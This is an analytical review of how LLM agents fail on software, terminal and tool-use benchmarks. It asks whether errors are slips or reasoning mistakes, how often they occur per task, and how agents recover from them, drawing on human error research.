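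METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would be a better test of slips on easy work. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Existing data provide little evidence about success rates this high. Ord notes that the Weibull curve fits the available data about as well as METR's curve but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with about 230 in METR's current set.

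## What failed agent runs are blamed on, from weaker to stronger models

To find out why agents fail, several groups of researchers have read the logs of failed runs from more than one model and given each run a label such as "poor planning" or "syntax error". In some of these studies, weaker models more often get stuck on a step, and stronger ones more often stop without properly checking their work. But most of the labels don't separate slips from mistakes, and most of the studies report each label's share of failures rather than how often that kind of failure occurs, so we can't conclude from them that slips disappear first.

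### Agents that repeat a failed step

In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read a small random sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, and gave each run one label for why it failed.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
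| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

After a command produced an error, GPT-4 often ran it again without trying anything else. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap as wide as 12 to 2, with GPT-4 higher, would arise by chance only about once in 500 samples. The other differences could plausibly be due to chance.

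Stronger models' better recovery from slips probably explains part of the fall. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and tried many times to fix it before giving up. In a similar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, and its first repairs added indentation errors and duplicate methods. It then rewrote the whole file and got past the problem.

The software around the model also changed. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time. For o1, METR used a program that generated six possible actions at each step, had the model score each one twice, and ran the one with the highest score. METR switched because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. Choosing from six options makes it easier to leave a loop, so the improvement may not be due to o1 alone.

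Newer models show a similar difference. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran five models twice on each task in Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work by typing commands. GPT-5.4 then picked the fault most responsible for each failed run. Repeated steps accounted for 23% of failures by the researchers' own 32-billion-parameter model, but at most 7% for any of the four stronger models.

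The researchers class repetition as an "execution" failure, along with disobeying the specification and not recognising when to stop. A second class, "verification", covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

| Model | Execution | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 56–60% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23% | 57–60% |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28–31% | 47–60% |
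| CLI-Universe-32B | 44% | 27% |

"Execution" failures here are not all slips, because an agent that disobeys the specification may have misunderstood it, which is a mistake. A mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its action is closest to Norman's definition of a slip, but the researchers put that in a third class, "coherence".

Repetition is hard to classify too. An agent may repeat a command because it has lost track of an earlier attempt, which would be a lapse, or because it expects the command to work this time, which would be a mistake. It may also be continuing a pattern in its own earlier text, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

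### Missing checks and missing steps

Half of o1's failures in METR's sample came from abandoning the task early, which included submitting an answer without checking it. In one METR task, the agent had to find a figure in the "AR report" among local files. o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed.

METR then gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the request. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because it searched more broadly. The guess followed from a poor choice of search term, so the failure was at least partly a reasoning mistake, even though the guess looks careless.

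Early submission is also one of the few errors an agent can't correct in METR's tasks, because it can't change an answer after submitting it. It can usually fix other mistakes by editing a file again or rerunning a command.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the two leading models differed in how they failed to verify their work. In 36% of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a check that was too shallow to catch the problem. In 47% of its failures, GPT-5.3-Codex skipped the check or got it wrong. A shallow check is a mistake, because the agent did what it meant to do but chose an inadequate test. A skipped check could be a lapse, or the agent may have decided that no check was needed.

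A check matters only if there is an error to catch, so most verification failures must follow an earlier error. The label doesn't show whether that error was a slip, such as one wrong character in a file path, or a reasoning mistake, such as choosing an unsuitable algorithm. The strongest models may therefore still make many slips, even though a high share of their failures are verification failures.

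*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied omitted steps more directly. It tested six models on 580 scenarios, such as managing a calendar or a customer's orders, and compared each model's tool calls with a reference sequence. A typical omission was failing to check for conflicts before creating a calendar event.

Omitted tool calls made up about 57% of failures by GPT-5.2 Pro, 52% to 55% by Gemini 3 Pro and 46% to 48% by Claude Opus 4.5. For two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, the share was 36% to 40%. Those two repeated calls more often, and DeepSeek also chose the wrong tool more often.

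GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this pattern. Its overall scores were close to those of the two weaker models, but omissions made up about 55% of its failures, almost the same share as for GPT-5.2 Pro. The two OpenAI models were also similar in the other failure categories. How a company trains its models may therefore affect how they fail as much as their capability does.

An omitted call is a lapse only if the agent intended to make it. Suppose an agent creates a calendar event without checking for conflicts. That is a lapse if the agent's plan in the log was to check first, but a planning mistake if it never considered conflicts. Naik and colleagues compared the calls with their own reference sequence rather than with the agent's stated plan, so their label can't distinguish lapses from planning mistakes.

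Their attempts to prevent failures provide some indirect evidence. Reason's scheme suggests that instruction should help with mistakes and checks with slips. General safety instructions raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but Claude Opus's by only 0.4. Automatic checks before each tool call, one of which looked for skipped tools, raised Opus's score by 5.7 points. These results are roughly what we would expect if many of Opus's failures were slips.

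However, the checks rescued only 30 of the 151 scenarios that Opus had failed in one setup, while spoiling 2 of the 429 it had passed. Nearly half of its failures involved an omitted call. If most of these omissions were simple lapses, prompt reminders should have rescued more than a fifth of the failed scenarios. But the checks ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have missed some omissions itself.

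### Broken code and misused tools

Slips and reasoning mistakes are somewhat easier to tell apart in programming. If a model normally writes valid code, a syntax error is probably a slip. Code that runs but does the wrong thing is more likely to reflect a reasoning mistake.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on substantial changes to real software, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one label for the cause of failure. The percentages in the paper's text don't match its table of counts, so the shares below are calculated from the counts.

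| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool misuse | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 11% | 8% | 70% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 37% | 23% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 19% | 30% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33% | 26% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12% | 23% | 42% | 10% |

There is no clear trend from the weakest model to the strongest. Deng and colleagues conclude that weaker models struggle with syntax and tools, but GPT-5, which solved the most tasks, has by far the highest share of tool failures. Syntax errors make up the same share of failures for Claude Opus 4.1 as for Qwen3 32B. Loops seemed typical of weaker models in the other two studies, but in this one they are most common in Claude Sonnet 4. That model also ran out of context in about a third of its failures.

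GPT-5's 70% may reflect how failures were labelled more than how the model behaved. Nearly three-quarters of its failed runs ended without a submission, and every such run received one of three labels: tool misuse, too much context, or a loop. The labelled runs had limits of 50 turns and $2, so an agent that was merely slow could easily have been labelled "tool misuse". GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the tasks in the paper's main results, so it could probably solve many of those it failed in the labelled runs.

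An older study, *AGENT-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025), counted several kinds of error on 828 tasks involving images, video and tools, without limiting each run to one label.

| Model | Correct final answers | Formatting errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 1,101 | 589 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20% | 800 | 370 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 413 | 321 |

The formatting errors include malformed arguments and several tool calls in a step that should have had one. They are probably slips if the model can usually follow the format. Between the least and most accurate models, formatting errors fell by 62% and reasoning errors by 45%. The difference is larger between InternVL3-8B and GPT-4o, where formatting errors fell by 48% and reasoning errors by 13%. But these are very different models from different companies, and the bad formatting may have caused some of the low scores.

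### Planning errors that include slips

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that weaker models fail mainly in execution. The study collected 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A GPT model had 64.9% of its failures labelled "planning error", compared with 46.5% for a somewhat more successful Claude model. The paper identifies these models inconsistently, as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in the main text but as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a figure caption.

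The paper's definition of "planning error" covers both badly constructed plans and wrong actions taken "despite having an appropriate high-level plan", such as a command with a syntax error or the wrong option. Norman would call many of those wrong actions slips. The weaker model made more mistakes if every planning error counts as one, but we can't tell from the total whether it mostly planned badly.

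The mix of tasks also inflates the GPT model's figure. For the database and robot-arm tasks, the researchers labelled only GPT runs, and planning errors made up 79.3% and 94.9% of failures, respectively. In the robot tasks, the model wrote a complete list of movements for the software to carry out, so even one wrongly copied coordinate would have been an error in the plan. On the website tasks, where the researchers labelled runs by both models, planning errors made up more than 72% of each model's failures.

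Some clear lapses were labelled as something else. In one shopping task, the agent found that a cancelled order had cost $365.42 and wrote that it would report the total after opening the Video Games page. It never reported the total, and kept moving between pages until it reached the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues present the run as an example of "history error accumulation".

Their category closest to a lapse is "catastrophic forgetting", where an earlier instruction is still in the context but the agent stops following it. It accounts for at most about 2.5% of the GPT model's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. "Memory limitation" was much more common in the GPT model (18.3%) than in Claude (2.2%), but it includes cases where the software had already removed the information, which hardly count as forgetting by the agent.

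### Sorting the labels

The table below sorts the labels from all six studies, except "other", by whether their definitions mostly fit slips or mistakes. A label is "undecidable" if its definition covers both or leaves out what the agent intended.

| Study | Slip | Mistake | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | None | Poor planning or tool choice | Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning; early abandonment; repeating failed actions |
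| Deng and colleagues | Syntax error | Wrong file | Wrong solution; not following instructions; missed edge case; tool misuse; too much context; loop |
| Hua and colleagues | Mismatch between reasoning and action | Weak verification | Disobeying the specification; repeating steps; not recognising when to stop; context loss; derailment; stopping early; missing or incorrect verification |
| Naik and colleagues | None | Wrong tool | Omitted call; invalid or missing parameters; repeated calls; wrong order |
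| Wang and colleagues | Catastrophic forgetting | False assumption; misunderstood instruction | Planning error; environment; history error accumulation; memory limitation |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Invalid arguments; several calls in one step; badly formatted answer | Misread image; wrong spatial reasoning | No response; thoughts without an action |

By this count, 26 of the 40 labels are undecidable, 8 are mistakes and 6 are slips. Other readers would classify a few of them differently. A "wrong solution", for example, is probably a mistake in most cases, but it could be a slip, such as a plus sign where the model meant a minus. With "wrong file", the agent may have believed it had the right file, which would be a mistake, or it may have mistyped the path, which would be a slip.

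Most of these labels describe what went wrong in the task, which a developer needs to know first to fix the agent. Few record whether the agent's action matched its stated intention.

### From shares to failures per 100 tasks

If the success rate is known, multiplying a label's share of failures by the failure rate gives the number of failures of that kind per 100 tasks:

failures of one kind per 100 tasks = share of failures × (100 − success rate)

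The late-2023 GPT-4 succeeded at 30% of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main set of longer software tasks, and o1 at 54%. If the failures that METR labelled are typical of that set, the estimates are:

| Failures per 100 tasks | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 27 | 3 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 18 | 23 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 14 | 10 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 9 | 9 |
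| Other | 2 | 1 |
| All failures | 70 | 46 |

Slips fell by almost 90% while planning mistakes hardly changed, but only if repeating a failed action counts as a slip. Otherwise, the table contains no clear slips to compare. The planning figures are very uncertain because they come from 4 runs and 6 runs. Given sampling error, the true rate of planning mistakes could be about 4 to 20 per 100 tasks for GPT-4 and 4 to 16 for o1.

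SWE-Bench Pro allows a similar comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Some of its failure counts are too high to be right, such as 789 labelled failures for GPT-4o on 731 tasks. The estimates therefore use each label's share of failures and the published success rates.

| Failures per 100 tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 25 | 6 |
| Wrong solution | 31 | 8 |
| Wrong file | 8 | 2 |
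| Tool misuse | 27 | 52 |
| Everything else | 5 | 6 |

Syntax errors and wrong solutions both fell by about three-quarters. If syntax errors are roughly slips and wrong solutions are roughly reasoning mistakes, the two kinds declined together. Tool misuse doubled, which could change that conclusion because some of those failures may be slips, but much of the increase may come from runs that hit a limit. The models in each pair differ in both generation and training to reason, so neither comparison shows which difference reduced the errors.

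In the tool-call scenarios, omitted calls were a larger share of failures for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 47%) than for DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 37%), but this comparison is misleading because Opus failed less often. Opus made the right calls in about 82% of scenarios and DeepSeek in 73%, which works out to roughly 8 omissions per 100 scenarios for Opus and 10 for DeepSeek. Opus also chose the wrong tool much less often, about 3 times per 100 scenarios against 7. But it had more invalid or missing parameters, about 3 per 100 against 1. These errors include slips such as writing a date in the wrong format.

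For Terminal-Bench 2, Hua and colleagues give a matching solve rate only for their own model, which solved 33.4% of the tasks. That implies about 29 execution failures and 18 verification failures per 100 tasks. They labelled failures from Claude Opus 4.6, whose predecessor, Opus 4.5, solved 57.8%. If Opus 4.6 did no better, it had about 7 execution failures and 24 verification failures per 100 tasks. It would have to solve around 70% of the tasks to have as few verification failures as the smaller model.

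None of these comparisons shows mistakes disappearing while slips continue at the old rate. Loops and broken code became much rarer, and in the two cases where such a failure can be compared with something like a mistake, it declined at least as fast as the mistake did. Omitted calls and missing checks are the best candidates for slips that persist, but they are also the hardest to classify.

### One label per failure

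Even these estimates count only failures that ended a run. A model that gets stuck early has no chance to submit its answer too soon. By these estimates, o1 avoided about 24 loops per 100 tasks that GPT-4 would have fallen into. If a fifth of those runs later ended in early submission, that would explain the whole increase in abandoned tasks, even if o1 was no more inclined to give up than GPT-4. Similarly, a wrong plan can hide a slip. Comparing only the failed runs is harder still, because o1's failures came from harder tasks than GPT-4's.

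A judge that gives each failed run a single label also has to choose between causes. Suppose an agent mistypes a path, doesn't check the output, and submits an empty file. The judge could reasonably blame the path or the missing check, but it would record a slip only if it blamed the path. The error it labels as most important may not be the one that started the failure. Deng and colleagues' judge read only the last 20 turns, so it could easily miss an error near the beginning of a run.

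The judges are another source of uncertainty. GPT-5 labelled its own failures on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.4 labelled those of GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2. Wang and colleagues had two experts label the same 40 failed runs, and the experts' agreement was 0.61 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge scored 0.84 against one human annotator, so it seems to apply the categories consistently. But consistent labelling can't separate slips from mistakes when a category includes both.

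Counting errors in every run, successful or not, would avoid several of these problems. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) do some of this in *WORLDBENCH*, which tests nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. They count malformed actions per task and check whether the agent changed any file it should have left alone. An agent can complete the task and still fail the second check, for example by updating the right spreadsheet but accidentally overwriting another. A study that labels only failed tasks would miss that error.

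## Which errors start a failed run and which are caught

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines runs step by step, which shows the order of events that a single label for a failed run leaves out. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 bioinformatics analyses. Human annotators marked the first error in each run that had one. A language model then sorted 6,967 errors from the software and terminal runs into ten families. The researchers call all of these errors "mistakes", including the slips.

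### What counts as an error

Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response, and the annotators judged only the first two. A step is an error if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, rather than only reading a file or a page.
- The decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

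An error can meet the third condition even if a later step offsets it and the agent succeeds. But the condition probably excludes a typo that the agent corrects in its next command, so the data leave out many quickly corrected slips.

Two annotators working independently reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step went wrong first.

A cascade error follows from an earlier error in the same run, and any other error is a root error. The judge model read each log with the wrong steps already marked, labelled each of those steps root or cascade, and named the step that had caused each cascade error. Many of the logs came from *CodeTracer* by Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), who had traced failures by hand. They worked back from the failing test to the step that produced the failure, then to what had led to that step, and continued until no earlier step contained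 an error.

### Actions fail most often, but bad plans come first

The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Family | Share of all errors | Root errors within the family | Share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Six smaller families | 13.2% | 45% | 13% |

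Action errors include invalid commands, wrong options and repeated steps. Most are cascade errors, but they are so common that they still form the largest family of root errors. Planning and reasoning errors outnumber them only among the first errors in runs. In the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first error, that error was a planning or reasoning error in 46% and an action error in 24%. Later root errors include new slips in runs that had already gone wrong.

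Some action errors are slips, in which the action contradicts the agent's own correct intention, but others, such as choosing an unsuitable tool, are mistakes. Even if every root error in the action family were a slip, slips would make up only about 16% of all errors. Lapses look even rarer, since the whole memory family, which includes forgetting a sub-goal, accounts for 1.2%.

A count of slips would be unreliable. When a second model judge repeated the sorting, the two judges' agreement was 0.66 on an error's family and 0.64 on whether it was a root or cascade error, but only 0.30 on the finest category, the level that identifies slips. Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories. Both judges were Google models, so they may also share biases that their agreement would not reveal.

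### One false belief and four rejected commands

An invented run shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. An agent has to total a company's sales for 2026.

| Step | What the agent does | Error | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumes that the data are in a PostgreSQL database and writes this into a settings file | Reasoning | Root |
| 2–5 | Runs four PostgreSQL commands, which the computer rejects | Action (four errors) | Cascade from step 1 |
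| 6 | Lists the files, finds an SQLite database and gets the total from it | None | |
| 7 | Means to save the total as "sales_2026" but types "sales_2025" | Action | Root |

Five of the six errors are action errors. The two root errors are one mistake (the false belief) and one slip (the filename). The four rejected commands are not slips, because the agent did what it planned to do. Slips therefore make up a sixth of all the errors but half of the root errors.

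Now suppose a newer model makes the same assumption and the same typo, but looks at the files after the first rejection. Its action errors fall from five to two. A study that treated action errors as slips would report 60% fewer slips, although the model slipped as often as before.

### What happens after the first error

In runs with an identifiable first error, agents went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. When they did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. Without a visible sign of failure, they caught the error in only about one run in seven. In about 84% of failed runs, the last step was correct taken on its own.

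Errors also came in clusters:

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Increase | about 14-fold | about 11-fold |

If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a run of wrong steps would last an average of 1 / (1 − 0.404), or about 1.7, steps in software tasks and about 2.4 in terminal tasks. Self-conditioning may partly explain why errors cluster, but a false belief can produce the same pattern by making each step wrong until the agent abandons the belief. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also make errors look clustered, even if no error caused another.

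Root errors made up 58% of errors in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. A count of late errors will therefore consist mostly of consequences of earlier ones.

In software repairs, the agents' reasoning showed no awareness of the first error in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the error but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong, and from a passing test that the repair worked, even if it never works out what the error was. Terminal tasks provide less of this feedback.

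Within each kind of task, agents recovered at almost the same rate whether or not they noticed the error. Software agents recovered about three-quarters of the time in both cases, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Noticing may still help, because agents may be more likely to notice the most damaging errors. The researchers describe the figures on noticing, recovery and differences between domains as directional. These figures exclude the 43% of failed runs that had no identifiable first error.

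### No breakdown by model

The software and terminal runs came from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2-Instruct. The paper doesn't break down root errors, noticing or recovery by model, so its main results can't show whether more capable models slip less.

*CodeTracer* reports each model's success rate at different limits on the number of rounds an agent could take. With a limit of 10, GPT-5 solved 38.7% of tasks and the other four models solved 10% to 13%. With a limit of 40, GPT-5 solved 47.1% and the others 29% to 38%. Raising the limit to 150 or more added at most about four percentage points for any model, and nothing for GPT-5. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with a wrong early hypothesis spend their extra rounds on fruitless exploration. But many runs would have ended within 40 rounds anyway, so a higher limit couldn't have helped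 them.

### Why people notice slips more easily

Reason expected people to catch their slips more easily than their mistakes. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he says that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and are still debated even when someone detects them.

A person can notice a slip by comparing the result with what they intended, as when someone who meant to type 0.5 sees 5 on the screen. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996) point out in *HCI in Italy* that this comparison fails for a mistake, because the intention itself is wrong. A physician who calculates a dose with the wrong formula and writes it down accurately will find that the written dose matches the one they intended.

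Allwood's study of students solving mathematical problems supports Reason. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reports that the students noticed 87% of their execution errors but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. *Human Error Types* gives average figures for Rasmussen's three levels:

| Level | Share of errors made | Noticed | Noticed and corrected | Share of errors left |
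|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (slips and lapses) | 61% | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| Rule (mistakes) | 27% | 73% | 50% | 34% |
| Knowledge (mistakes) | 11% | 70% | 25% | 21% |

The last column is each share of errors made multiplied by the fraction that people fail to correct. Slips and lapses are 61% of the errors made but 46% of those left uncorrected. The levels differ much more in how often people correct errors than in how often they notice them.

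Other evidence is mixed. Alexander describes a 1987 study in which people searched a database under two conditions. In one, they missed similar shares of their slips and lapses (16%), rule-based mistakes (14%) and knowledge-based mistakes (18%). In the other, they missed 5%, 6% and 32%. A 1962 study of hospital nurses found that they noticed none of the 93 medication errors that an observer recorded. More than a third of those errors were omitted doses, which leave nothing to see.

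Alexander's analysis of 245 aviation incidents found no significant difference in who detected slips, lapses and mistakes. Air traffic control caught most errors of each type. But a pilot who immediately corrects a wrong setting has no incident to report, so the sample leaves out many slips that pilots caught themselves.

Rahman and colleagues don't report how often agents notice each family of error, so it is unclear whether agents show the same asymmetry as people. Error messages should make many slips easier for agents to catch than a badly chosen algorithm, but some slips, such as the wrong filename in step 7 of the invented run, produce no error message.

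### Making fewer errors or catching more of them

The number of slips that survive is the product of two factors:

uncaught slips = slips made × fraction missed

A model that makes 10 slips per 100 tasks and misses half of them leaves 5 uncaught. It could reduce this to 2.5 by making 5 slips instead of 10, or by missing a quarter of its slips instead of half.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on the two factors. It tracked individual errors by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Two language models proposed the annotations, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as recovered once the agent had removed it or got around it, whether or not the agent finished the task, which is a less strict standard than the one Rahman and colleagues set. The table is calculated from the published counts.

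| Model | Errors per run | Fraction not recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 54% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 34% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 39% | 0.31 |

Unrecovered errors fell by two-thirds from the older Claude model to Sonnet 4.5, which made fewer errors and recovered from a larger share of them. If Sonnet 4.5 had recovered only as often as its predecessor, it would have left 0.55 errors per run unrecovered. If it had made as many errors as its predecessor but recovered at its own rate, it would have left 0.66. Making fewer errors therefore contributed somewhat more to the drop than recovering more often.

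The difference in recovery doesn't seem to come from easier tasks. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% and Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. But the counts combine slips with mistakes, so they don't show whether the newer model improved mainly on one kind.

Recovering from only some errors helped agents little. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. They may have learned from the first repair, or the errors that recur may be easier to fix.

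### Self-correction and thinking models

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into three tasks: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and correcting it. A model that needed all three and succeeded at each 80% of the time would correct only 0.8³, or about 51%, of its errors. But agents can sometimes recover without detecting or locating the error. In 172 of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error and got past it while continuing the task.

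Locating errors is hard even for strong models. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first error in other agents' runs. The best score was 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on terminal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 7.2% on software repairs. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task, did better than these much larger models. When it chose among several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. A specialised checker can therefore reduce the fraction of errors missed without any improvement in the agent.

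Planted errors give a cleaner test of correction because every model gets the same ones. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' own reasoning and let them continue. One model noticed a wrong number, writing that the problem gave a discount of 30%, not 50%. All the models corrected some errors, but only DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. R1 was also among the largest models tested, so its size may have helped. On one set of maths problems, two ordinary models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered about as well as QwQ, a thinking model with 32 billion.

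Asking a model to review its finished answer is less reliable. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five non-thinking models reviewed their answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where more answers were right to begin with. Calculation errors made up 25.1% of the successful corrections and conceptual errors 24.2%, but the models may not have caught both kinds equally often, because these shares also depend on how many errors of each kind there were.

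A hardware fault is much like a planted slip, because it can corrupt a tool call even when the agent's plan was right. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents recovered from only 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed calls, depending on the model. Some recovered after noticing that their intended change had not happened, and others after comparing their call with the tool's required format. Agents may recover from ordinary slips more often, because a faulty chip could also corrupt the second attempt.

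Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the same error message could lead to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. Software that changed how messages were delivered raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software produced no measurable gain on a set of 24 tasks that also included silent corruption.

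None of these studies separately measures the fraction of slips and the fraction of mistakes that are missed as models improve. An experimenter could do so by planting either a wrong digit or a wrong formula at the same point in a solution, with equal effects on the answer, and giving both versions to several sizes of one model, with thinking on and off. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) already includes a useful control, placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In its example, a model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but doesn't correct the same statement in its own reply. Such a model can do the sum, so a lack of arithmetic ability can't explain its failure to correct itself.
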